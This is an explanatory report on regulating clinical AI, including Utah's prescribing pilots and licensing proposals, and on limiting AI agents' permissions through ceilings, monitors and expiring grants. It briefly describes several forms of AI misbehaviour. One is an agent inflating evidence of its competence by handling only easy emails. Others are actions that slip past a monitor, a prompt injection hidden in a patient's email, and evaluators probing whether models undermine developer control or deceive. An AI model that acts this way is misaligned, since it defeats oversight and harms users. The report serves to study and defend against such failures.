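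This test would stop a company from calling sampling "physician review" to avoid the stricter rules. It also addresses supervision that exists only on paper, which has been common for nurse practitioners. The workload rule will be the hardest to enforce. A regulator might need to know how long physicians spend on each case and how often they catch planted errors.

The draft says a system without meaningful review belongs in a supervised trial, but does not call it unsafe. Under current rules, a trial can last at most three years, including extensions, so legislators may eventually have to choose between ending a successful pilot and giving it a permanent legal basis. California's legislators faced a similar choice.

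### Which steps followed evidence?

Utah usually let AI systems take on new tasks before it had direct evidence about those tasks, but it has been slower to reduce supervision.

| Step | Evidence available | Did the step follow evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| January: Doctronic starts renewing | The company's study of 500 urgent-care visits | No, but a physician approved each renewal |
| April: Legion's agreement | Two monthly reports from Doctronic | Mostly no; none of the data concerned Legion's system |
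| After April: fewer drugs, and a threshold for each group | Clinicians' criticism and early reports | Yes, as far as it went |
| Through at least August: Doctronic stays in phase 1 | A small sample, reviewed by its own physicians | Yes; the evidence did not yet justify less supervision |
| October: Nolla may diagnose and prescribe | Five months of another company's renewals | No, but two physicians must approve each prescription |
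| November: the draft law | No known results from phases 2 or 3 | Partly; it keeps such systems in trials |

The urgent-care study was a weak basis for renewals because it did not test whether a long-term drug was still suitable. It found that the system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits and its treatment plan matched in 99%. Starting without direct evidence can be reasonable, since a trial is one way to get it. Having physicians approve every renewal was a sensible way to fill the gap, provided they read each case carefully.

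Approving more companies is harder to justify on the same grounds. Each new pilot can produce useful evidence, but someone has to check its reports. Utah's legal services sandbox ran into trouble partly because a small office lacked the staff for vetting and monitoring, and the AI office could fall behind in the same way if it approves many of the 40 proposals.

The move to phase 2 will be the first time Utah reduces supervision of Doctronic's system. The state has begun an independent evaluation of the company's data. If officials wait for the results and set a pass mark before seeing them, they will have much better evidence for this decision than they had for the launch.

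## Can AI systems be licensed and supervised as nurse practitioners are?

An AI system could hold a licence much like a nurse practitioner's, with a defined scope, a period of supervised work and a regulator able to withdraw it. Physician supervision would be harder to copy, and it has often been a formality even for nurse practitioners. Regulators would also need rules that nursing has never needed, because a company can change its software overnight and use one system to treat any number of patients.

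In the United States, the FDA normally reviews medical software as a device. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) notes that the agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks. Generative models fit the process poorly because the same model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and advise a patient. By April 2026, the FDA had not authorized any, according to *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026).

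### Four proposals

*The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) based its plan directly on state nurse practitioner laws. Bressman and colleagues, including Shachar, later proposed a full licence for AI. In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a federal version in the medical journal *JAMA*. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

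The remaining proposal, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), is the Cicero Institute's model bill for state legislatures. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the institute.

| Proposal | Who licenses | What the AI must show | Who supervises | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrell and colleagues | The FDA, which also sets the level of oversight | Good evidence for its level of risk, from data that represent its patients | Physicians at the clinic, except for the lowest-risk products | Unsettled: possibly the physician if supervised, the developer and institution if not |
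| Bressman and colleagues | Ideally a new federal board | Passes in technical exams, then a supervised pilot; new tests every year | Clinicians, to a degree that depends on the function | Clinician and institution for riskier functions; developer as autonomy grows |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | A new office in the federal health department | Passes in medical licensing exams, then good results on cases that clinicians review | Clinicians during the trial; monitoring afterwards | The institution that uses the AI carries "real responsibility" |
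| Cicero Institute | A state licensing official | Results at least as good as a reasonably prudent human provider's | A clinician who can intervene, or nobody case by case if fully autonomous | The company, with a cap on some damages during the trial |

Morrell and colleagues studied the rules in Massachusetts, Arkansas and Florida and derived three levels of oversight for AI products. The lowest-risk products would work independently. At the middle level, a clinic's physicians would write a collaborative protocol stating which of the product's functions they had switched on and how they would check its work. For example, a physician might review every tenth prescription from a system that treats ear infections, and every prescription for a child. At the strictest level, a physician would review every decision before it took effect.

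Reviewing every tenth prescription is a weak check on rare mistakes. If five of 500 prescriptions were wrong, the physician would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of them. She might also miss an error in a prescription she reviewed. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that clinicians supervise AI poorly because they lack training and time, and tend to trust automated recommendations over other information. Morrell and colleagues would require training for supervising physicians, which addresses only part of the problem.

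Morrell and colleagues also write that states relaxed their oversight of nurse practitioners because evidence of safe care accumulated, but shortages, lobbying and employers' demand contributed too. A regulator who expects AI to follow the same path should therefore not assume that each relaxation will follow good evidence.

### Exams and supervised practice

Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the U.S. medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases, much like a physician's residency. If it did well, it would be licensed for a defined scope in that setting. It might take medical histories and recommend next steps, but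 not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would need renewal every year or two.

Bressman argues that passing such an exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because a model can excel at test questions and still invent facts, flatter the patient or fail unpredictably in a real clinic. He is probably right, but both proposals also require supervised work, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Supervised work would be a better test than the exam if the reviewers read the cases carefully.

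It is harder to decide what result would be good enough. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether a state should accept 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy from a system that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called Bressman and colleagues' plan "a clever thought experiment". They liked its flexibility, but thought a central regulator would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before anyone used it. They also doubted whether medical boards could develop the expertise to license AI, and found it unclear who would be responsible for its mistakes.

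Under Bressman and colleagues' proposal, which Penn LDI sets out in a table, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable under a restricted licence or for riskier functions, and the developer would become liable as the AI gained autonomy. This would give developers a reason not to ask for more autonomy than their products could handle. But the proposal could be unfair to a clinician who had no realistic chance of noticing the AI's mistake. In its October 2026 brief on liability, the American Medical Association instead proposes considering each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm.

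### The Cicero bill's two-thirds rule

The Cicero Institute's bill would license a company as a new kind of health care provider. A company could begin with a system that a clinician supervises, then submit its safety data and ask for full autonomy. The director of the state's licensing division could grant that alone. But any general rule that materially restricted what licensed AI may do would need:

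- a two-thirds vote of a nine-member board that the governor appoints;
- written findings that substantial evidence shows a risk to patients;
- proof that no milder restriction would address the risk.

A new safety rule would need a two-thirds vote, or six of the board's nine members, so any four could block it. The bill reserves four seats for people with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI and ethics, and another four for licensed clinicians, so either group could block one on its own. The director could still suspend a single company without the board's vote.

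The institute justifies the rule by arguing that established professions use regulation to keep out competitors. That concern is reasonable, since North Carolina's dentists did this with teeth whitening. But the bill would make it hard to adopt any broad restriction, including those unrelated to professional rivalry. It would also treat AI services as authorized unless someone identifies a specific risk, and bar other licensing boards from restricting their use.

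The bill describes its approach as the "same proven governance model" that nurse practitioners followed, but nurse practitioners had no comparable protection. For example, Georgia's medical board reinterpreted, after many years, the law on paying supervising physicians. The bill's test for what a licensed AI service may do is much closer to Idaho's 2024 pharmacy law. The bill allows any act that the law does not expressly prohibit, that fits the system's validated abilities and that meets the standard of care.

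Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026, and neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The idea is still spreading, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, which publishes model laws for state legislators, has a nearly identical bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a separate federal bill that would let AI count as a prescriber where a state authorized it and the FDA approved it. That bill was still in committee in April 2026.

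The AMA accepts AI licensing only in a limited sense, which its October framework defines as permission to work "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". In November, *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announced an AMA policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. The AMA has an interest in this distinction because physicians would lose work to independent AI, as they could to independent nurse practitioners. The distinction is still useful, because permission for one function is easier to test and limit than permission to act as a provider.

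### Software that changes after approval

AI that updates itself may behave quite differently within months of FDA clearance, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026). Nurse practitioners also change after they qualify, and many switch specialty without formal training, but a nurse usually changes gradually, and the change affects only her own patients.

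Under Morrell and colleagues' proposal, the FDA would review a learning system again only if a change both fell outside the developer's approved plan and gave the system a new intended use. Suppose a company made its prescription renewal system less cautious, so that it referred 10% of patients to a physician instead of 28%. The system would decide many more cases alone, but its intended use would still be renewal, so the change would not require a new review. The annual tests that Bressman and colleagues propose might catch this, but a company that updated its system every month would release about a dozen versions between tests.

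The first version of the Cicero Institute's bill, *The AI Medical Services Act*, required companies to keep a copy of every version of their system for two years. The August 2026 version exempts parts of the system that a company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. As a result, a company's records might not show that the supplier had changed the model.

Companies can change software after it is approved, which makes it more likely that an AI system's authority will expand unnoticed. A regulator could reduce this risk by licensing a specific version and requiring permission for each new one. This would delay improvements, so it would make sense to let companies release urgent fixes immediately if the fixes only made the system more cautious.

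### One system, many patients

A state has to license each additional nurse practitioner, so its register shows how fast the profession is growing. A single AI licence could cover ten patients or a million, so the number of people who depend on a system can grow without any new decision by the regulator, unless the licence limits it.

The Cicero bill lets the director cap the number of patients during the trial period, but the cap has large exceptions. With a physician's referral or attestation, a company could treat, outside the cap, anyone who lived in an area short of health professionals, had several chronic conditions or could not get timely care from a suitable clinician. These patients may have the most to gain, but they could also make up much of the demand for the service, and the cap would not limit their numbers.

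Clinics that use the same software are also exposed to the same faults. Suppose 500 clinics each use one system for 200 patients a year, and a fault seriously harms one patient in 2,000. About 50 patients would be harmed each year, but roughly 450 clinics would see no cases and most of the others would see only one. A physician at any one clinic would have little reason to suspect the software. A regulator who received reports from all the clinics would have 50 similar cases to compare.

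Clinics that each supervise their own copy of an AI system can more easily miss a gradual expansion of its authority, but pooling their results makes the expansion easier to detect. Thoroughly testing one copy also reveals a good deal about others that run the same version with the same settings, whereas testing one nurse practitioner reveals little about her colleagues.

Compensation could also be a problem. The Cicero bill gives malpractice cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example, but says the amount should reflect the number of patients. Split among the 50 patients in the example, $3 million would be $60,000 each.

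### Discipline without a person

*The Autonomous AI Physician* (Duffourc and Giovanniello, 2024) points out that legislators wrote licensing and malpractice law for people. A nurse practitioner who exceeds her competence may lose her livelihood, and a board can question her about her reasoning. Suspending an AI system's licence stops it from working, but the threat of suspension affects only the people who build and sell the system.

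That may be enough if the company has a lot to lose. The Cicero bill weakens the incentive by capping damages for pain and other non-economic harm during the trial period, except in cases such as gross negligence. The company must name a physician as medical director, but that role alone does not make her liable for the AI's decisions. Under Bressman and colleagues' plan, a board could require changes to a model, put it on probation or suspend it, and would publish its decisions in a database of disciplined models. The board would need to link a model's record to its successors, or a company could escape a bad record by releasing a new version.

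Because software cannot be personally disciplined, its authority is probably somewhat more likely to expand unnoticed. A nurse asked to do unfamiliar work can refuse or report it, and the risk to her own licence is one reason to do so. Software can refuse only if its developers have made it recognize the limit, and those developers may work for the company that wants the limit moved.

### Vendors who ask for more

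Nurse practitioners campaigned for wider authority, and hospitals that stood to gain supported them. With AI, the vendor requests wider authority for a system that has no career or income at stake. The vendor also often owns the results that a regulator needs to judge the request. Bressman describes an emerging pattern in which companies "define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators of their adequacy", and promise to study performance after launch.

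Investors are also interested in the comparison with nursing. In *The Rise of the Nurse Practitioner*, published by the investment firm Oak HC/FT, Greenberg (2026) calls the growth of nurse practitioners and physician assistants one of the biggest shifts in health care in fifty years and considers what that growth means for clinical AI.

Vendors' interest in growth makes it more likely that AI systems will gain authority, but the public may still notice. If the regulator publishes a vendor's petition for more autonomy, opponents can respond. The danger is greater when a vendor can get the same result by changing a setting, or when nobody outside the company can check the data behind the petition. Independent testing would help in both cases.

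### Changes that take a day

California took more than eight years to get from an application for its abortion-care pilot to a permanent law. Anthropic made automatic approval the default for many Claude Code users a week after announcing it. Slow lawmaking can keep competent people from doing useful work, but it also gives opponents time to learn what is happening.

A licence would slow some changes to clinical AI, but not all of them. Under Morrell and colleagues' plan, a physician could amend the clinic's protocol to switch on another FDA-approved function. She would have to keep the protocol on site and show it to a regulator on request, so a regulator who never asked might not know about the change. The plan lets states and hospitals add stricter rules, so they could require clinics to report such changes.

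The Cicero bill would speed up the licensing decision. Once an application was complete, the director would normally have 90 days to decide. If the deadline passed without a decision, a company that swore it met the minimum requirements would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days. The bill would also generally require the state to license a company that already held an unrestricted authorization in a state with similar protections, without requiring another trial. One state's decision could therefore spread much faster than full practice authority did, because nurse practitioners had to persuade each legislature separately.

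Authority is more likely to expand unnoticed when changes are fast, particularly when they are made through settings. Public notice and a waiting period before each increase in autonomy would restore some of the time to object.

### Better records and repeatable tests

AI has an advantage over nursing in its records. Nobody knows how much supervision most nurse practitioners received in states that required it. Software can record what each patient said, what the system decided, which version made the decision and how long a physician spent reviewing it. If a company made its system refer fewer patients, a regulator with these records could see the referral rate fall from 28% to 10%.

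Good records make unnoticed expansion less likely, but only if the regulator receives and reviews them. Ordinary incident reports are a poor substitute for these records. Morrell and colleagues cite an FDA estimate that people report only 0.5% of medical device incidents.

Regulators could also test every new version of an AI system on the same 1,000 secret cases before its release, whereas a nurse who took the same exam twice would remember some of the questions. Rittenberg and colleagues note that generative models are probabilistic, so the regulator would need to run each case several times to measure how much the answers vary. It should compare the results with those of both the first licensed version and the latest one, so that small changes do not add up unnoticed.

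Repeated tests make it harder for a company to expand what its system does unnoticed. They work best for clear decisions, such as whether to renew a prescription, and less well for long conversations with worried patients. The regulator would have to keep the test cases secret, or developers could train their systems to pass them.

### Permissions that can be withdrawn at once

A regulator can order a company to switch off an AI system's function for every patient on the same day, and the system has no career or tuition debt at stake. Withdrawing authority from a profession is usually slower and affects people who have spent years training. When Washington closed its paralegal licence, it let people who already held it keep working.

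Fast withdrawal can limit the harm from an expansion once someone notices it, but it does not make the expansion easier to notice. It may also make regulators more willing to approve an expansion, because they expect to be able to reverse it. That expectation could be wrong if patients come to depend on the system. In Bergman's rural clinic, switching off the AI might leave people without care.

The Cicero bill requires each company to have a plan for closing down, including the transfer of patient data within 72 hours. The transfer would preserve patients' records but would not give them another clinician. A regulator who wants to be able to withdraw an AI system's authority therefore has to make sure enough human clinicians remain available to take over.

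## Who reviews the permissions of AI agents, and what limits have been proposed?

Outside regulated fields such as medicine, a person can usually give an AI agent more authority without anyone else's approval. Employers may restrict what their staff can allow, and the vendor chooses the default settings. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI mainly study the companies' models and safeguards. Researchers have proposed firmer limits, including a ceiling on authority that an agent cannot raise however well it performs, but there is little evidence yet of how these limits would work in an ordinary office.

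### What each reviewer can do

| Reviewer | Can see | Can refuse | Can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Each permission prompt, and the rules she has saved | Any action that prompts her | Her saved rules, but often not what the agent has done |
| Company administrator | Company settings, and whatever records the product keeps | A tool or mode for all staff | Company settings |
| Vendor | Usage across many customers | Features it considers unsafe | Its own defaults, through an update |
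| Outside evaluator | Models, tools and records covered by its agreement with the vendor | Nothing | Nothing, though it can publish criticism |
| Regulator | What a law or agreement makes companies report | In Utah, the next phase of an AI prescribing pilot | In Utah, the whole agreement |

The user is the only reviewer who sees each request as it arrives, but may not remember what they have already allowed. An administrator can restrict everyone at once, for example by turning off automatic approval, but may not know why a particular employee wanted a permission. Vendors see the most, because they can compare the habits of many customers. When Anthropic made automatic approval the default for many customers, no outside body seems to have had the power to block the change.

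None of these reviewers has to look at all of an agent's permissions together. A person could give an agent access to her email in March and a shared drive in May, then let it send messages automatically in July. Each permission might look reasonable, but together they would let the agent send the company's files to anyone.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to its offices and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does. The six employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

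METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, and it decides what material falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are an improvement on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not do so or redact anything.

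More access does not necessarily mean that the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October.

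METR's remit at Anthropic covers the company's models, safety practices and handling of risk, so METR can probably examine how Anthropic tests the automated check in Claude Code. The remit does not seem to include the permissions that customers give their agents, and even if it did, METR could not refuse or reverse them. An earlier pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, also concerned agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

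OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The work described so far is narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
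- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results it produces. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on training tasks.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

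*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing its focus as models "during training and internal use", so the first assessments don't cover customers' permissions. The results could still help customers indirectly, for instance if METR found that OpenAI's monitors missed certain harmful actions and customers relied on similar monitoring.

Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how these restrictions limit its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September.

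Testing a model can also reveal little about a particular customer's agent. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that testing only the model may miss the effect of its harness, the software that connects it to tools, EconoTimes reported. Permission rules are part of that software. If two companies run the same model, but one company's agent can only read email and the other's can also make payments, the risks will be very different.

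EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic plans to suggest by mid-December how governments could support such evaluators, covering who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent.

### What governments require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or override its output, and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a system that approves actions automatically could comply if someone could monitor it properly and intervene.

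Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Even then, it would probably not cover an ordinary email agent, though it probably would cover one that screened job applications. The Act also requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. A large expansion of an agent's authority might trigger this requirement, but a series of small expansions, each below the threshold, probably would not.

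Singapore addressed agents more directly in January 2026, when its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for them. It advises organizations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying the agent, to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and to check that this approval remains effective. The last recommendation is particularly useful because people often stop reading permission prompts. But the framework is voluntary and sets no penalties for companies that ignore it.

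The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the more basic problem of how other systems can identify an agent and tell what it may do. It announced an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre has a project on agents' identity and authorization. A NIST concept paper from the same year treats identity and authorization that change over time as an emerging problem for standards, according to Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). This work does not appear to have produced any binding requirements yet.

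Identity matters because an agent often acts through its user's account. A mail server may be unable to distinguish the agent's messages from the user's, so it cannot apply a stricter limit to the agent. The same problem contributed to the failure at Amazon, where Kiro had the broad permissions of the engineer whose role it used.

### An email agent that asks to send

Suppose the office manager of a dental clinic uses an agent to answer email. It can read the inbox and write drafts, but she sends every message herself. After a month she has sent 180 of its 200 drafts unchanged, and the agent requests permission to send replies on its own.

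She could approve an ordinary allow-rule in a second. Depending on the product, the rule might cover every recipient and stay in force until she remembered to delete it. Nobody would check whether she had read the 180 drafts.

The proposed limits would treat this request differently.

### Certificates that cap autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels according to the user's role. The definitions below follow the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses these levels for agents that companies build for their own use and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

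| Level | User's role | Who does what | The clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action | Writes a reply when told to |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and agent plan and act together | Shares the work of answering the inbox |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks for expertise and preferences | Prepares replies and asks how to handle a complaint |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only in specified risky situations | Sends routine replies, but asks before writing to a stranger |
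| 5 | Observer | The agent acts alone and the user can only monitor it | Sends everything while the manager reads a log |

An autonomy certificate would set the highest level at which a particular agent may operate. The clinic's agent is asking to move roughly from level 3 to level 4. If its certificate stopped at level 3, the manager, who is tired of pressing send, could not approve the request by herself. Someone would first have to show that the agent was ready for level 4.

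A level is a fairly crude limit, though, because it describes how much the user is involved but not what the agent can do. A level 4 agent that may only confirm appointments is much safer than one that may also send patients' records. An agent might also need different levels for different tasks, such as level 5 for sorting mail and level 3 for answering complaints. A useful certificate would therefore have to list the tasks and the data as well as the level.

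The levels also allow the "user" to be another AI system. A certificate that required an approver would have to specify whether the approver must be a person or could be a second model, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

### A ceiling that good performance cannot raise

Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose a stricter limit in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*. When a user gives an agent authority, she sets three things:

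- a ceiling, which is the full set of effects that the agent may ever have under this grant;
- the authority that is active at the start, which must lie within the ceiling;
- a "transition envelope", which lists the kinds of change to the agent or its task that the grant can survive.

Software outside the agent's control, called a monitor, then checks each action. The agent's active authority can shrink at any time. It can grow only if it meets conditions that the user set at the start, and never beyond the ceiling. In symbols, if *B* is the ceiling and *P*ᵖʳᵒᵖ is the authority proposed, the authority that takes effect is

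*P* = *P*ᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ *B*,

meaning only the part of the proposal that lies inside the ceiling.

Suppose the office manager had set a ceiling that allowed the agent to read the inbox, write drafts, and send messages without attachments to people who had already written to the clinic. At first, the agent could only read and draft. It now proposes to send messages to anyone. If it has met her conditions for an expansion, the monitor lets it send messages within the ceiling, so it can write only to existing correspondents. She would have to issue a new grant to let it write to strangers.

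Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent cannot have a protected effect outside the ceilings its user has set, provided that:

- every protected action passes through the monitor;
- the monitor's description of an action includes everything the action will really do;
- all active authority, including any that the agent passes to another agent, lies within a ceiling that the user set;
- the agent cannot tamper with the monitor.

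In the proof, an action's effects fall within the monitor's estimate of them, which falls within the active authority, which falls within the ceiling. The proof holds even if an attacker controls the model, because it does not rely on the model behaving well.

The assumption about describing actions will probably be the hardest to satisfy. For example, the clinic's monitor might detect only a short message with no attachment, while the mail program has turned a file into a link that anyone can open. The agent would then have exceeded its ceiling by sharing a file.

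The guarantee also does not cover harm from actions the ceiling allows. Suppose a patient emails the clinic and hides an instruction in the message telling the agent to send him next week's appointment list. The agent is allowed to read the inbox and reply to him, so it could reveal other patients' names without exceeding its authority. Preventing this would require a separate control on where information can go. The ceiling would still stop the agent from sending the list to a stranger.

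### When evidence of competence is not enough

Many guides to managing agents recommend giving them more autonomy as they perform well. Zhang and Zhang do not object to this below a ceiling, but they argue that good performance should never raise the ceiling. The agent often produces the evidence used to justify giving it more autonomy. The clinic's agent could build up a long run of unedited drafts by answering only easy messages, which would show little about how it would handle a hostile one.

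If agents earn authority in stages and an agent can produce the evidence for every promotion, the scheme guarantees only the limits of the highest stage, even while the agent is at the lowest. The office manager should therefore choose her ceiling as if the agent already had every permission it allows. If she is not comfortable with the agent sending messages at all, she should leave that permission out.

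She can get a stronger guarantee by requiring something the agent cannot produce, such as a new signature from her or a test controlled by an independent evaluator. A fixed date would also work, since the agent cannot make it arrive sooner. Similarly, Utah's AI office must approve each new phase of the prescribing pilot, regardless of the company's own figures.

### Grants that expire, and changes that suspend them

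Even under a ceiling, an agent's authority tends to rise without falling again, because the evidence that it can do a task, such as sending routine replies, does not disappear. Zhang and Zhang recommend a decay rule that removes any permission the agent has not used for a set number of steps. A grant can also include a budget of protected actions. If the clinic's agent had a budget of 200 sent messages and sent 25 each working day, the manager would have to renew the grant after eight working days.

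Making permissions expire reduces the authority that agents have but no longer need. It does not lower the worst case much, because an agent that earned a permission once can usually earn it again. It also helps only if someone considers each renewal, since a manager who renews every grant without reading it just replaces many small prompts with a few large ones.

The transition envelope deals with a different problem, which is that the agent may no longer be the one she approved. It covers six overlapping kinds of change:

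| What changes | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| The model, instructions or memory | The vendor replaces the model |
| Tools and access | The agent gains access to the billing system |
| Delegation | It starts using a second agent to manage appointments |
| The stage of the task | It goes from drafting to sending |
| What it trusts | It saves text from a patient's email as a standing instruction |
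| The safeguards | Someone turns off logging |

If a change is not on the manager's list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well within the ceiling. Suspension means that the manager has not approved the agent in its present form and does not necessarily mean that the agent is dangerous.

An agent can go from drafting messages to sending them with the same model, memory and tools, so a system that checks only for new tools would miss the change. The change matters because a sent message, unlike a draft, usually cannot be taken back, and revoking the permission would only prevent further messages. A clinic could make sending somewhat more reversible by holding each message in the outbox for ten minutes.

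### Authority that shrinks when the evidence stops applying

An agent can also become unsuitable because its circumstances change. Shajari's system, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), ties an agent's authority to the evidence that currently supports it. Evidence counts only if it is valid and applicable. A test result is valid if it is genuine and has not expired, and applicable if present conditions match those of the test. A policy then determines how much authority the remaining evidence justifies, up to a ceiling set by the responsible person or organization.

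Suppose the clinic let its agent send replies after it passed a test on 500 ordinary messages about appointments. The clinic then takes over an oral surgery practice, and patients start writing about bleeding and painkillers. The agent did pass its test, but the test no longer applies to much of the inbox. Under ACCA, the clinic's policy could return the agent to drafting until it passed a test on the new kind of message, after which its authority could grow again.

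Every change in authority also gets a new number, called an epoch, so that an agent can't use an old approval after its authority has shrunk. If three replies were waiting in the outbox under epoch 7 when the clinic's system moved to epoch 8, the mail gateway would reject them as out of date. The agent would have to ask for approval again under the new limits.

OWASP, a security organization, describes a similar failure in purchasing. An agent gets approval for a purchase, its user then lowers the spending limit, and the purchase goes ahead on the old approval. Checking authority only at the start of a task would miss this. Shajari acknowledges that other systems also reject outdated approvals, and says his main contribution is to connect an agent's authority to evidence that still applies.

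ACCA works only if a person or system notices that conditions have changed. A system can easily detect that a test has expired, but it is harder to detect that patients have started asking different questions. If the clinic's system missed that change, the agent would keep sending replies about bleeding.

The table compares the rules for the clinic's agent. The details would depend on how the manager set them.

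| Event | Ordinary allow-rule | Fixed ceiling | ACCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks to reply to existing correspondents | One approval may be enough | Allowed if it meets the conditions for expansion | Allowed if current evidence supports it |
| Agent asks to write to anyone | The same approval may cover this | Existing correspondents only | Existing correspondents only, under the same ceiling |
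| Vendor replaces the model | Rule continues | Grant suspended unless the envelope allows the change | System checks whether earlier tests still apply |
| Patients start asking about medicines | Rule continues | Ceiling stays the same | Agent may return to drafting |
| Agent sends nothing for months | Rule continues | Permission lapses if there is a decay rule | Authority shrinks if the evidence expires |

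A clinic could use both the fixed ceiling and ACCA. The ceiling would limit the damage if the evidence were misleading, and ACCA would reduce the agent's authority in situations where the ceiling was too high.

### What has been tested, and what it might cost

Shajari has tested a prototype of ACCA only with a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. In his scenarios, the agent's authority shrank and recovered as the evidence changed, and the system rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. These results are useful evidence that the rules can work together in software, but they do not show how reliably the system would detect important changes in a real business. He also did not test the stronger protection needed when authority changes between the final check and the action.

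Zhang and Zhang offer a proof but no measurements. They suggest testing how often harmless changes suspend a grant, how often an agent exceeds its original limits after a change, and how often users must give permission again. Autonomy certificates are still a proposal, although companies can already use the five levels to classify their agents.

Some parts of these schemes exist in other systems. Progent, which limits the tools an agent can use, narrows permissions automatically but requires approval to widen them. ConLeash is designed to reduce both excessive permissions and repeated prompts. Zhang and Zhang suggest that such systems could enforce a ceiling, so a company would not have to build everything from scratch.

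Suppose the clinic's agent prepares 40 replies a day and the manager needs about 15 seconds to check each one. Approving every message would take her about ten minutes a day. If a ceiling let 34 routine replies go out automatically, she would spend about a minute and a half checking the other six.

An envelope that is too strict could cancel out this saving. If the agent updates its memory 20 times a day and each update suspends the grant, the manager again spends ten minutes a day on approvals, at 30 seconds each, and replies wait whenever she is away from her desk. She would also have a strong incentive to approve without looking. If memory updates never suspended the grant, these delays would disappear, but the agent could keep its permissions after adopting an instruction from a stranger's email.

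The certificate would probably cause the longest delays. If the clinic needed a new certificate every time the model changed, and each certificate took three weeks, the agent might spend much of the year at a lower level than it could safely handle. Allowing minor updates without a new certificate would help, but someone would have to decide which updates were minor.

### Who should set the ceiling?

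A fixed ceiling stops the agent from expanding its own authority, but the user can still expand it. The office manager can issue a new grant with a higher ceiling whenever the old one gets in her way, so the agent's authority could grow in small steps.

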